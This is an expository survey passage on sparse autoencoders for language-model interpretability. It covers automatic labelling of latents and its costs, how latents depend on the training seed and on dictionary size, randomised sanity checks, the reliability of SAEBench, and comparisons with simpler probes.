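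### Better labels for neurons

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, improved OpenAI's method and applied it to every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their most effective change was to write many descriptions of each neuron and keep the one with the highest score. For one neuron, four of five descriptions scored below 0.3, including one about technical terms and one about stability. The fifth, which described word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", scored 0.86.

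Scoring so many attempts with a large model would have cost too much, so Choi's team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict activations from descriptions. They also trained the description-writing model on its own best attempts. After this training, it needed 50 attempts to match the average score that the untrained version would reach with about 150. Because Llama's neurons are gated, the team wrote separate descriptions for each neuron's strongest positive and strongest negative activations.

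The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. One of the researchers also labelled 100 neurons by hand, taking an average of 3.6 minutes for each. At that speed, describing every neuron twice would take one person nearly 28 working years. The machine's descriptions also scored slightly higher on average than the researcher's, at 0.61 against 0.55.

The comparison is a little unfair to the researcher, who wrote about three descriptions per neuron while the machine wrote 25. The scoring model had also been trained on machine-written descriptions. When the team used an ordinary Llama model to score both sets, the machine's descriptions still scored higher, but by 0.38 to 0.34. The drop in the machine's score from 0.61 to 0.38 shows how much a score depends on the scoring model, so one can't conclude much from the difference between 0.61 and the average of 0.15 that OpenAI reported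 for GPT-2 XL.

Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their labels mostly describe each neuron's strongest activations, since 20 of the 25 passages used for scoring came from the top of its range. For example, they found neurons labelled as about the Bible that were also active on unrelated text.

### Labelling latents

At 4.6 cents each, labels for the 34 million latents would cost about $1.6 million. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, greatly reduced the price, mainly by simplifying the scoring. Because a latent is inactive on almost every token, they reasoned that a label should mainly help a reader predict when the latent is active, and that predicting its exact strength on every token matters less. They therefore treat a label as a yes-or-no classifier.

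In their pipeline, Llama 3.1 70B reads 40 short passages that activate a latent, with the active tokens marked, and writes a label. A second copy of the model then uses the label in one or more tests.

In the detection test, the model reads whole passages and uses the label to decide which ones activate the latent. Given a label about the "tight end" position in American football, it should accept a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski and reject one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In the fuzzing test, markers surround some tokens in each passage, and the model decides whether those tokens activate the latent. It should accept the passage about Gronkowski if the markers surround "tight end", but reject a passage where they surround "about". The two tests catch different mistakes. If a latent responds to a common word only in certain contexts, a label that names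 only the word can score well at fuzzing and badly at detection.

Paulo's team also tried a cheaper test that uses no chat model. A small network turns the label and the passages into vectors, and the score depends on whether the passages that activate the latent are closer to the label than the others are. The table gives the team's estimated prices for scoring each label on 100 passages, using Llama 70B wherever the test needs a chat model. The last column applies the same prices to the largest Sonnet dictionary.

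| Step | Per 100,000 latents | For 34 million latents |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the labels | $20 | $6,800 |
| Scoring by vector similarity | $50 | $17,000 |
| Scoring by detection | $588 | $200,000 |
| Scoring by fuzzing | $676 | $230,000 |
| OpenAI's scoring, whole passage at once | $3,600 | $1.2 million |
| OpenAI's scoring, one token at a time | $18,700 | $6.4 million |

Checking the labels costs far more than writing them. The cheaper version of OpenAI's scoring requires probabilities that the companies behind the best closed models don't share, so researchers using those models have to run the scoring one token at a time. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that would raise the last figure in the table to about $74 million.

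Scores from the tests that need less computing agree reasonably well with human ratings. Paulo's team had people rate how well the labels of 81 latents described particular passages. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for OpenAI's kind of score and 0.59 for detection. Vector similarity had a correlation of only 0.32, so it is best for weeding out very bad labels.

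Latents scored clearly higher than neurons. The next table shows median accuracies, where guessing would give about 0.5. The passages covered each unit's full range of activity, from weak to strong. For the neuron rows, the team counted only the 32 most active neurons on each token, which made neurons easier to label than counting 256.

| Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Latents with randomly assigned labels | 0.51 | 0.51 |
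| Latents of an untrained autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B, neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 latents | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 latents | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 262,000 latents | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The labels for Llama's neurons were barely better than guesses, although Choi's labels for neurons in the chat version of the same model beat a human expert's. The results most likely differ because the labels were tested on different passages. Choi's team scored their labels mostly on the strongest activations, where many neurons have a recognisable pattern, while the tests in the table include weaker activations. Choi's team also made 25 attempts to label each neuron, using a model trained for the purpose, so their labels may have been better.

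The results for latents are good but far from perfect. A typical label for the larger Gemma dictionary leads the scorer to misjudge about one passage in four. A better labeller might not help much, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a human both wrote labels that scored about the same as Llama's on these tests. (The human's labels did score higher on OpenAI's test, by 0.36 to about 0.30.)

### Labels that fit only part of a latent

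A label written from a latent's strongest activations often fails on its weaker ones. One Gemma latent responds most strongly to the word "buffer". When Llama was shown the passages that activated it most, it wrote a label describing buffers as things that separate or protect. When Paulo's team instead showed Llama a random sample of the passages that activated the latent, the label also mentioned "buff" and the television character Buffy. The second label scored higher at detection (0.93 versus 0.74), even though it lists several unrelated things.

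Random samples improved the scores on average, but not for every latent. Another latent responds to descriptions of food, often leftovers. Llama's label from the top passages identified this pattern and scored 0.89, while its label from a random sample was a vague one about prepositions and possession that scored 0.54. The label based on the strongest activations was better even at predicting the weak ones. A researcher can't know in advance which kind of sample will suit a latent, so it seems sensible to write labels from both and score them across the whole range of activations.

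### Labels that fit several latents

Splitting makes labels harder to test, because a large dictionary can have many latents with similar meanings. A July 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo's paper, uses the example of a latent that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, since it would also fit a latent that responds to "stop" in "bus stop". But the broad label would do well in most tests, because a random passage that doesn't activate the latent is unlikely to contain "stop".

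EleutherAI exposed some of these failures by having a language model write new sentences to match labels. For a significant fraction of labels, the sentences did not activate the latent. Some of those labels probably left out a necessary part of the context, though the model may also have written poor examples.

Rare latents make small errors matter more. Suppose a label leads a reader to the right answer on 90% of passages that activate a latent and on 90% of those that don't, which would be an excellent result in the tests above. Most latents are active in fewer than one passage in 1,000. If someone used the label to search ordinary text for a latent that rare, the share of matching passages that really activated it would be

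$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.1 \times 0.999} \approx 0.9\%.$$

More than 99 out of 100 matches would be false alarms. Detection scores don't show this, because Paulo's team used equal numbers of passages that did and didn't activate the latent. Researchers can use labels to find promising latents, but should then look at their actual activations.

One remedy for broad labels is to look for counterexamples. OpenAI had GPT-4 suggest text that might prove its description of a neuron wrong, measured the neuron's activations on that text, and let GPT-4 revise the description. This raised the scores. For latents, EleutherAI proposed using passages that activate a similar latent, which would force a label to distinguish "don't stop" from "bus stop". But similar latents are often active together, so a passage chosen as a counterexample may activate both. EleutherAI hadn't solved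 this problem when it published the post.

### Triggers and effects

Even a label that perfectly predicts when a latent is active can leave out how the latent affects the model's output. EleutherAI found a latent in a small Pythia model that activated on prepositions, conjunctions and punctuation with no obvious pattern, but the tokens it made more likely were forms of the same pronoun, such as "she", "her" and "herself".

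Paulo and colleagues designed an intervention score for such cases. They add a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes a few words, and show the result to a second model. If $z$ is a label for the latent's effect, its score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{steered text})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big],$$

where $p$ is the probability that the second model gives to the label after reading the text. The score is high if the steered text makes the label much easier to guess. A strong enough push could make almost any latent look meaningful, because the model would just repeat one word. The team therefore compares latents only when they change the model's predictions by the same amount.

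In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, the latents scored higher than those of an untrained autoencoder, which suggests that the score measures something real. Latents with poor fuzzing scores tended to have slightly better intervention scores. One such latent made the model write words about reputation but had no simple trigger, so the usual method would have recorded it as uninterpretable.

Describing both triggers and effects therefore makes sense. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compares the usual labels with labels from two methods based on a latent's effects. Combining all three consistently gave the best predictions of both what activates a latent and what it does to the output. Descriptions of effects were often more abstract than descriptions of triggers, and sometimes the two together suggested a meaning that neither gave alone.

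### Reading the weights

Some of this information is available without running the model on any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, use only a latent's weights to find the tokens that would most activate it, as Dunefsky's team did, and the tokens it promotes most, as researchers did for the German neuron. One Gemma latent's effect is clear from the ten tokens it promotes most, which include "freezer", "frozen", "chilled" and "refrigeration". To count such latents automatically, Liu and Deng check whether the top tokens have similar spellings, whether the model represents them with similar vectors, and whether a few tokens stand out from the rest. About a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models passed all three tests on the tokens they promote. Llama 3 70B assessed a sample of latents without being shown the results, and its judgments mostly matched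 them.

The figure of a quarter depends heavily on the cut-offs, which Liu and Deng set so that half the latents in one chosen layer would pass each test. The differences between layers are more informative because they changed little when the cut-offs moved. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no latents in the early layers promote a clear group of tokens, but over half of those in the last layer do. Many latents in the early layers respond to a clear group of input tokens, but hardly any do after the first third of the model. So labels based on what activates a latent will probably be most useful early in the model, and labels based on its effects will probably be most useful near the end.

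Liu and Deng checked the predicted effects by switching latents off. In 88% to 100% of cases, depending on the layer and model, switching off a latent changed the score of its top token more than switching off a comparison latent did. The test is fairly easy to pass, since nothing in the comparison latent's weights pointed to that token. But the result does rule out later layers routinely cancelling the effect.

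The method can't describe the latents that fail its tests, which are the majority. Some of these may have a clear meaning that isn't tied to particular tokens, like the latent for errors in code. Others may help direct attention. Liu and Deng also calculate how strongly a latent would change which tokens the next layer's attention heads attend to, or how much attention its own token would receive. A latent could be important for this reason and still have no sensible description in words.

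*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) inserts a latent's direction into a language model's activations and trains the later layers to describe it in words. The trained model can label a latent from its direction alone, so there is no need to collect example passages for each one. It also works on latents it hasn't seen before, on separately trained dictionaries and, with a small added component, on latents from other language models. Even a fluent description still needs testing, though, and testing remains the step that takes the most resources.

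### Agents that run experiments

An AI agent can test a label as a human researcher would, by changing a sentence and checking whether the latent still responds. The best-known example is MAIA, which Atkinson and Feucht describe in their notes, but it works on image models. It can look up the pictures that most activate a neuron, generate new ones, edit them and use the results to plan its next experiment. For the neuron that responds to both cats and cars, it could generate a picture of each and find that neither label is enough on its own.

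MAIA's designers tested it on artificial neurons whose correct labels they knew. Human judges clearly preferred its descriptions to those from an older method that doesn't run experiments, and slightly preferred them to those written by people with the same tools. This is encouraging for language models too, because sentences are easier to edit than pictures. An agent could settle the question about "stop" by trying the word after "don't", "won't" and "bus". It could also strengthen the latent and read what the model writes, to test what the latent does as well as what triggers it.

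Using agents to label 34 million latents would be hard to afford, since each experiment adds to the cost, most of which already comes from scoring. EleutherAI suggests first labelling every latent with two cheap methods, then using an agent only where the two labels conflict.

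## Are the features an autoencoder finds the model's own?

An accurate label describes when a latent activates, but the latent could still be an accident of how the autoencoder was trained. This matters most to researchers who hope to list every feature in a model, for instance to check that it will never lie, because such a list has to describe the model rather than one training run of the autoencoder.

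A feature could belong to the model in several senses. It could reappear whenever researchers train a new autoencoder from a different random start, or persist as they make the dictionary larger. It could exist only in trained networks, or the network could use it to produce its output. A feature can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

### Training from a different start

A number called the seed determines an autoencoder's random initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same MLP block of Pythia-160M, changing only the seed. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

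The latents in a dictionary have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose had to pair them up before comparing them. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. An algorithm found the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

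Only 42% of the latents were shared, and only 30% for dictionaries of 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B. Even shared latents are not identical, since a similarity of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45°. But chance would almost never produce a match that close, and most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly different, so the exact cut-off probably matters little.

After training with seven more seeds, for nine autoencoders in all, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary still appeared in none of the other eight. This share fell slowly as the number of seeds grew, and the trend suggests that it would level off well above zero.

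Some of the unshared latents are readable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.87 at detection. Its closest match in the other dictionary responds to characters inside longer words. So a single training run can miss readable latents that another run would find.

Agreement depends on the set-up. Autoencoders with the older L1 penalty agreed more than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small L1 dictionaries on GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared. Agreement fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose also learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every autoencoder in the first Gemma Scope collection, so similarities between that collection's dictionaries for neighbouring layers may come partly from the shared starting weights.

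More data helps too, but the improvement doesn't show up in the reconstruction error. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was close to that of the full run, but only 2% of the latents strictly matched those of the full run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Someone who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would therefore get a dictionary that reconstructs about as well but contains mostly different latents.

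In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2. They then counted how often a similar decoder direction to each latent's reappeared in the other runs. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This is much higher than the figures from Paulo and Belrose, probably in part because Gerasimov's team didn't compare encoder weights. Latents varied widely around the average, with many reappearing in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none.

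The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to the surface form of the text. Labels for 39% of them mentioned a "substring", compared with 11% for the stable group. GPT-5 classified latents as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

As a group, these unstable latents occupy much the same part of the activation space in every run, so they aren't pure noise. If that part is a plane, three latents 120° apart are enough to reach any point on it. Another run could cover the same plane with three latents turned by 60°, and the best match between the two sets would have a similarity of only 0.5. Every latent would count as unstable even though both runs had found the same plane. In such cases, the plane is more plausibly the model's own than any latent in it.

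Like the seed, the scale of the data in each direction is an arbitrary choice that can affect which features an autoencoder finds. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) stretched artificial data more in some directions than in others, which changes how much errors in each direction count but leaves the information intact. Undoing the stretch before training raised the similarity between learned and true features from 0.51 to 0.91. The same correction made recovery worse on data generated in a different way, so no single scale is right for every model.

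### Making the dictionary larger

Splitting and absorption, illustrated earlier by base64 and "Lily", are the main reasons to doubt that latents stay the same as a dictionary grows. In the standard example, described by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues in 2024, a latent for words that start with L can stop responding to "lion" once the dictionary has a separate latent for that word.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, examined latents for the letter A in dictionaries of different sizes. They used embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector so that a computer can compare it with other texts. The table gives, for each beginning, the share of inputs that activated the general latent for "a".

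| Latents in dictionary | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

The smallest dictionary has one latent for nearly everything that starts with "a". At size 2,048, "ab", "ap" and "as" have their own latents, and the general latent misses most of those inputs. The largest dictionary again has a general latent, along with the narrow ones. Researchers who had seen only the first two sizes would probably have concluded that general latents break up as dictionaries grow.

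Before this result, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) had argued in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that no set of latents is privileged. They trained a second autoencoder, called a meta-SAE, on the directions of the first one's latents, and it broke many of them into smaller parts. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, summarises the argument as two claims: small dictionaries are incomplete, because they lack latents that would improve their reconstructions, and large dictionaries aren't made of basic units, because some of their latents combine latents from smaller ones.

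Grindrod illustrates the second half of the argument with coloured shapes. A small dictionary with five latents, for red, blue, green, circles and squares, would need two of them to represent a blue square. A larger dictionary with six latents, one for each combination of colour and shape, would need only one. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the six latents, although the five look more basic. Grindrod considers the argument preliminary because it relies on only two autoencoders.

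Peng and colleagues reply that basic units do exist and that large enough dictionaries will find them. They assume that every activation vector is a sum of feature directions,

$$f(x) = A\,z(x),$$

where the columns of $A$ are the directions, $z(x)$ gives the strength of each feature in the text $x$, and at most $K$ features are active at once. Suppose also that the features occur in enough different combinations. They then prove that any smaller dictionary that still describes every activation exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions at a time.

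They explain the idea with the example of someone who has a very small vocabulary and sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word "sidewalktree" would save effort on most days. But to describe a tree on its own, the person would need "sidewalktree" and another word meaning "no sidewalk", so the separate words "tree" and "sidewalk" work better overall.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every feature, so the more useful result concerns those. Rank the features from the most to the least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which the $i$-th is active. A dictionary with $m$ latents is guaranteed to recover feature $i$ if

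$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j > m} p_j,$$

where $C$ is a constant. In words, a feature must be common enough compared with all the features that don't fit in the dictionary put together. A larger dictionary leaves fewer features out, so it recovers more of the list, starting from the top. The guarantee is weak. If frequency falls with the square of the rank, a dictionary 100 times larger is guaranteed to recover only about ten times as many features, although simulated autoencoders did much better than this.

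To test the theory, they trained TopK autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on embeddings from Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. With principal component analysis, the share was usually close to zero and never more than 15%.

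The largest Gemini dictionary also contained over 100,000 pairs in which one latent covers a broad subject and the other covers part of it. For example, one chain of latents goes from food to potatoes to hash browns. So the larger dictionaries gained narrow latents without losing the broad ones, which is evidence against the idea that latents only get more specific as dictionaries grow.

These results support the theory, but mainly for the common features. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 latents, or 2% of the largest dictionary. Nobody can yet check whether the other 98% would survive in a larger one. The theory is therefore compatible with what Paulo and Belrose found, since a dictionary could have a stable core of common features and many rarer ones that change from run to run. Gerasimov's unstable latents, which are active less often, are also consistent with this.

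Dictionary size may also have little to do with the return of the general latent for "a". Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents in the smaller dictionaries and 128 in the largest two. When they allowed 128 in all of them, the dip at medium sizes disappeared. They suspect that splitting comes mostly from allowing too few active latents, and that Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet allowed too few. If so, allowing more is a fairly easy remedy. But on Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found that more active latents made dictionaries trained from two seeds agree less, so this remedy might reduce splitting but increase the dependence on the seed.

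It's unclear how much of this applies to models that generate text. An embedding model produces one vector per text, meant to record what the text is about. A residual stream has a vector for every token, and each must also encode grammar, position and whatever later layers need to predict the next word. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step.

Some earlier evidence from generative models is consistent with them. In Claude 3 Sonnet, common concepts nearly always had a latent, and larger dictionaries also had latents for rarer ones, as the theory predicts. But the theory assumes that sparse features account for the whole activation. In language models, larger dictionaries barely reduce part of the error, which suggests that this assumption is false there. I expect the stable core of features to carry over, but I am much less confident that larger dictionaries would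 eventually give a complete list.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

An autoencoder can find readable latents in a network that has learned nothing. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, and a language model could still write plausible labels for the latents. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount that the average scores in several settings were similar to those for trained transformers.

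The likely reason is that the text has structure of its own, which is also the explanation Bricken's team gave for their shuffled model. If the word "lion" always enters the network as the same vector, an autoencoder can learn a latent for "lion" even if the network hasn't been trained. A trained model may well use such a latent, so this doesn't make the latent wrong there.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead. They also ran a separate test on artificial data whose true features they knew. For the features, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and they made each data vector by adding about 20 of them. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and were set to use 20 at a time, so their size and sparsity matched the data. They counted a feature as recovered if some latent had a similarity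 of more than 0.8 to it.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly, although all three explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in 1 in 16 vectors and the rarest in about 1 in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

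The second result counts every feature equally, which makes it sound worse than it is. In this data, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature appears, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. TopK missed very little when features are weighted by how often they appear. That doesn't help a researcher looking for something rare and dangerous, but it explains how a reconstruction can be fairly good when most of the features are missing.

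Korznikov and colleagues think that realistic data would be harder still, since real features are correlated. In one respect, though, their data may be harder than a real model's. If $k$ features with random directions are active in $n$ dimensions, the others add noise of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{n}}$$

to a feature whose own signal is about 1. This gives 0.44 for the artificial data. For 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, it gives 0.26. Nobody knows how many features are really active in Gemma, so this is only a reason for caution.

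The experiment also shows a limit of the theory of Peng and colleagues, which covers only dictionaries whose loss is close to the best possible. The best possible dictionary here would have contained essentially all 3,200 features, and three of the four designs fell far short of that. Peng's team used TopK, the design that did best, so their results might be worse with another design.

For the test on real activations, Korznikov's team restricted autoencoders in three ways. In one version, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. In another, the decoder could learn, but each direction had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. In the last, the encoder weights stayed fixed at random values, so training could change each latent's threshold but not what else determines its response. If the usual tests measure whether an autoencoder has found the model's features,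 an ordinary autoencoder should easily outperform all three.

It often won only narrowly. The table shows BatchTopK autoencoders for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 active latents per token. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the most useful latent for a concept, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing measures whether swapping latents can change one fact without changing others, such as making Paris a city in Japan while keeping its language French.

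| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The comparison people usually quote takes the best handicapped version for each test. It gives 0.87 against the fully trained autoencoder's 0.90 for machine-written labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. No single handicapped version did that well on all three tests. The one that nearly matched the trained autoencoder at probing was much worse at editing.

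The trained autoencoders also beat the handicapped ones more often than these figures suggest. Across three layers in two models, their advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. In layer 19 of Gemma, the trained BatchTopK autoencoder scored 0.81 at probing, compared with 0.76 for the best handicapped one.

I also don't think "near its random start" is as strict a limit as it sounds. A similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37°, so a latent that starts at right angles to a real feature can reach a similarity of 0.6 with it, not far below the 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose required for a match. This objection is limited, however, because when Korznikov's team tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of at most 0.31 in the same situation, editing fell only to 0.68 and probing to 0.64.

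With a fixed decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should activate, so it isn't surprising that the latents can be useful for probing. It is more telling that about 30% of the fixed encoder's latents still got label scores above 0.7. With more than 70,000 latents, some will track almost any concept by chance, so a test that picks the best latent for each concept will make a large dictionary look better than it is.

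Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on sparse autoencoders, which seems right to me. If a test barely separates a trained autoencoder from a partly random one, the trained one may have learned little, or the test may be poor at detecting what it learned.

### How reliable are the tests?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited SAEBench, the collection of tests that most researchers use to compare autoencoders, and found direct evidence that some of the tests are poor. In part of the audit, Chanin ran each test five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random choices inside the test, so any difference between the scores was noise.

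Two tests did especially badly. Spurious correlation removal trains a classifier on misleading examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men, and checks whether switching off a few latents removes the bias. Targeted probe perturbation checks whether switching off the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category. In some settings, the second test's scores varied by more than 20% between runs on the same autoencoder.

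With 500 latents switched off, scores on both tests fell as training went on, as if an untrained autoencoder were better than a trained one. On artificial data with known features, the first test could rank good autoencoders below bad ones. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate autoencoders.

The other tests are better but still can't reliably detect small differences. For the kind of probing in the table above, Chanin estimates that two single runs have to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be meaningful. Korznikov's gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller. It was an average over three seeds, which makes it more precise, but it still wasn't statistically significant. The test found no clear difference between the two autoencoders, but that doesn't show they are equally good at isolating concepts.

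The most reliable test, though it has limits, was a newer form of probing that uses 113 datasets instead of 5. Running Korznikov's handicapped autoencoders on it would be worthwhile, because a close result would be much harder to attribute to noise. Chanin trained four slightly different Matryoshka autoencoders, each from three seeds, and only 7 of 34 measures reliably distinguished between them. On several of the others, a different autoencoder scored best for each seed. Some of the small improvements reported for new designs may therefore be due to luck.

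Another kind of comparison favours the autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how differently a unit behaves on texts about different concepts. In Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1, latents separated the concepts better than the models' own neurons did. This is decent evidence that latents are cleaner units than neurons, but it doesn't show that the models use them.

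### Does the model use them?

Gerasimov's team tested this by removing latents from their stable and unstable groups to see how much worse the model got. Unstable latents are active less often, so the team removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Removing the stable latents still did far more damage, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next token. The latents that depend most on the seed therefore affect the model least, at least individually.

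This result is reassuring, although it comes from one small model. It suggests that the low overlap between seeds exaggerates the problem, because the overlap measure counts important and trivial latents equally. But it shows only that the stable latents carry information GPT-2 needs. The model might still divide up that information differently.

Getting the expected behaviour by changing a latent can be misleading evidence, even though it seems stronger. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues (2024), which a model with two numbers can illustrate. The first number is 1 for one concept and $-1$ for another, but no later part of the model uses it. The second number controls the output and is always 0 in normal use. Suppose a researcher takes the diagonal direction between the two to be a feature.

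The researcher takes the activation $(-1, 0)$ and gives it the amount of this feature found in $(1, 0)$. This requires adding $(1, 1)$, which gives $(0, 1)$. The output changes because the second number is no longer zero, but the model never uses that number to change the output by itself. The experiment therefore makes the feature appear to control the answer through a change that doesn't occur in the model's normal operation.

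The opposite mistake is possible as well. A model may compute the same thing in two places, so that removing a feature it really uses has no visible effect. Reconstruction error is a further complication, because replacing an activation with an edited reconstruction also throws away everything the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Researchers can avoid this by adding only the change to the original activation:

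$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z),$$

where $z$ is the original code and $z'$ the edited one. This keeps the error in place, but it can still push the model into a state that no text would produce.

Lamsiyah and colleagues would count a targeted edit with the predicted effect as moderate evidence that a latent has a role in the model's computation. Stronger evidence would require controlling for the reconstruction error and checking other routes to the same answer. By this standard, Claude 3 Sonnet's latent for code errors has at least moderate support, because edits in both directions had the expected effects. Most latents in a large dictionary have a label but no such evidence.

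### Are latents units of meaning?

Philosophers have started to ask whether latents are the parts that make up word meanings. On one view, "king" means what it does because it combines features such as "royal" and "masculine". Holists think instead that a word's meaning consists in its relations to other words, so "king" means what it does because it is close to "queen" and "prince". Grindrod defends holism about language models, where the "whole" is the network of related words, not the neural network.

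Grindrod first argues that a good reconstruction proves nothing about meaning. Someone could print each English word on its own sheet of paper, cut every sheet into ten columns and rebuild many words from the same strips, but the strips wouldn't be parts of the words' meanings. The readability of the latents is better evidence, so Grindrod looks at some of them. In a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the word "growing" noticeably activates four latents in Bricken's dictionary. One responds to forms of "grow" and another to words that end in "-ing". The "grow" latent contributes nearly everything, so the others add little to the meaning.

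Grindrod concludes that latents are more like extra words than ingredients of words, and that they have their own places in the network of similar meanings. This requires latents to be countable. There is always a third direction between any two, but Grindrod doubts that anything meaningful lies halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems".

The argument works against the idea that latents are the atoms of meaning, but a model could still use a direction for "forms of 'grow'" even if that direction isn't a basic unit of meaning. Grindrod also relies partly on the claim that larger dictionaries move away from general concepts, which Peng and colleagues' results now put in doubt. Dependence on the seed is a problem for Grindrod too, because if two training runs divide the same plane into different latents, the holist has to explain which of them belong in the network.

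## Do autoencoders outperform simpler tools on practical tasks?

Researchers can test a dictionary by whether it helps with a practical task, since nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare it with. If latents capture the concepts a model uses, they should make it easier to detect those concepts in the model's activations or to change the model's behavior. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that a method that really improves understanding of a model should also improve results on a task that is hard to fake.

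Simpler tools have mostly matched or outperformed autoencoders on tasks where the researcher can name the concept in advance. The case for autoencoders is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, but researchers have tested this use much less.

### Detecting a known concept

Kantamneni's team trained probes on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a named athlete plays basketball. (The probing test that did best in Chanin's audit of SAEBench also uses these datasets.) They recorded Gemma 2 9B's layer 20 activations on the last token of each text. They passed these through a Gemma Scope autoencoder and kept the 16 or 128 latents whose average activations differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. They then used those latents to fit a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. The competing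 probes used the original activations and included another logistic regression, a nearest-neighbour method and a small neural network.

With so many datasets, an autoencoder probe will do best on some of them by luck. The team therefore compared how well a hypothetical practitioner would do with and without autoencoder probes among the available methods. For each dataset, the practitioner tries every method, keeps the one that does best on one set of examples, and uses it on another set. When training data were plentiful and balanced, the practitioner picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse on average than without that option.

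That result didn't surprise the team, since an ordinary probe with enough data already works well. They had expected autoencoders to help in harder conditions, where a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. So they cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one answer as rare as 5%, and mislabeled up to half the training examples. On average, autoencoder probes brought no meaningful improvement at any level of difficulty.

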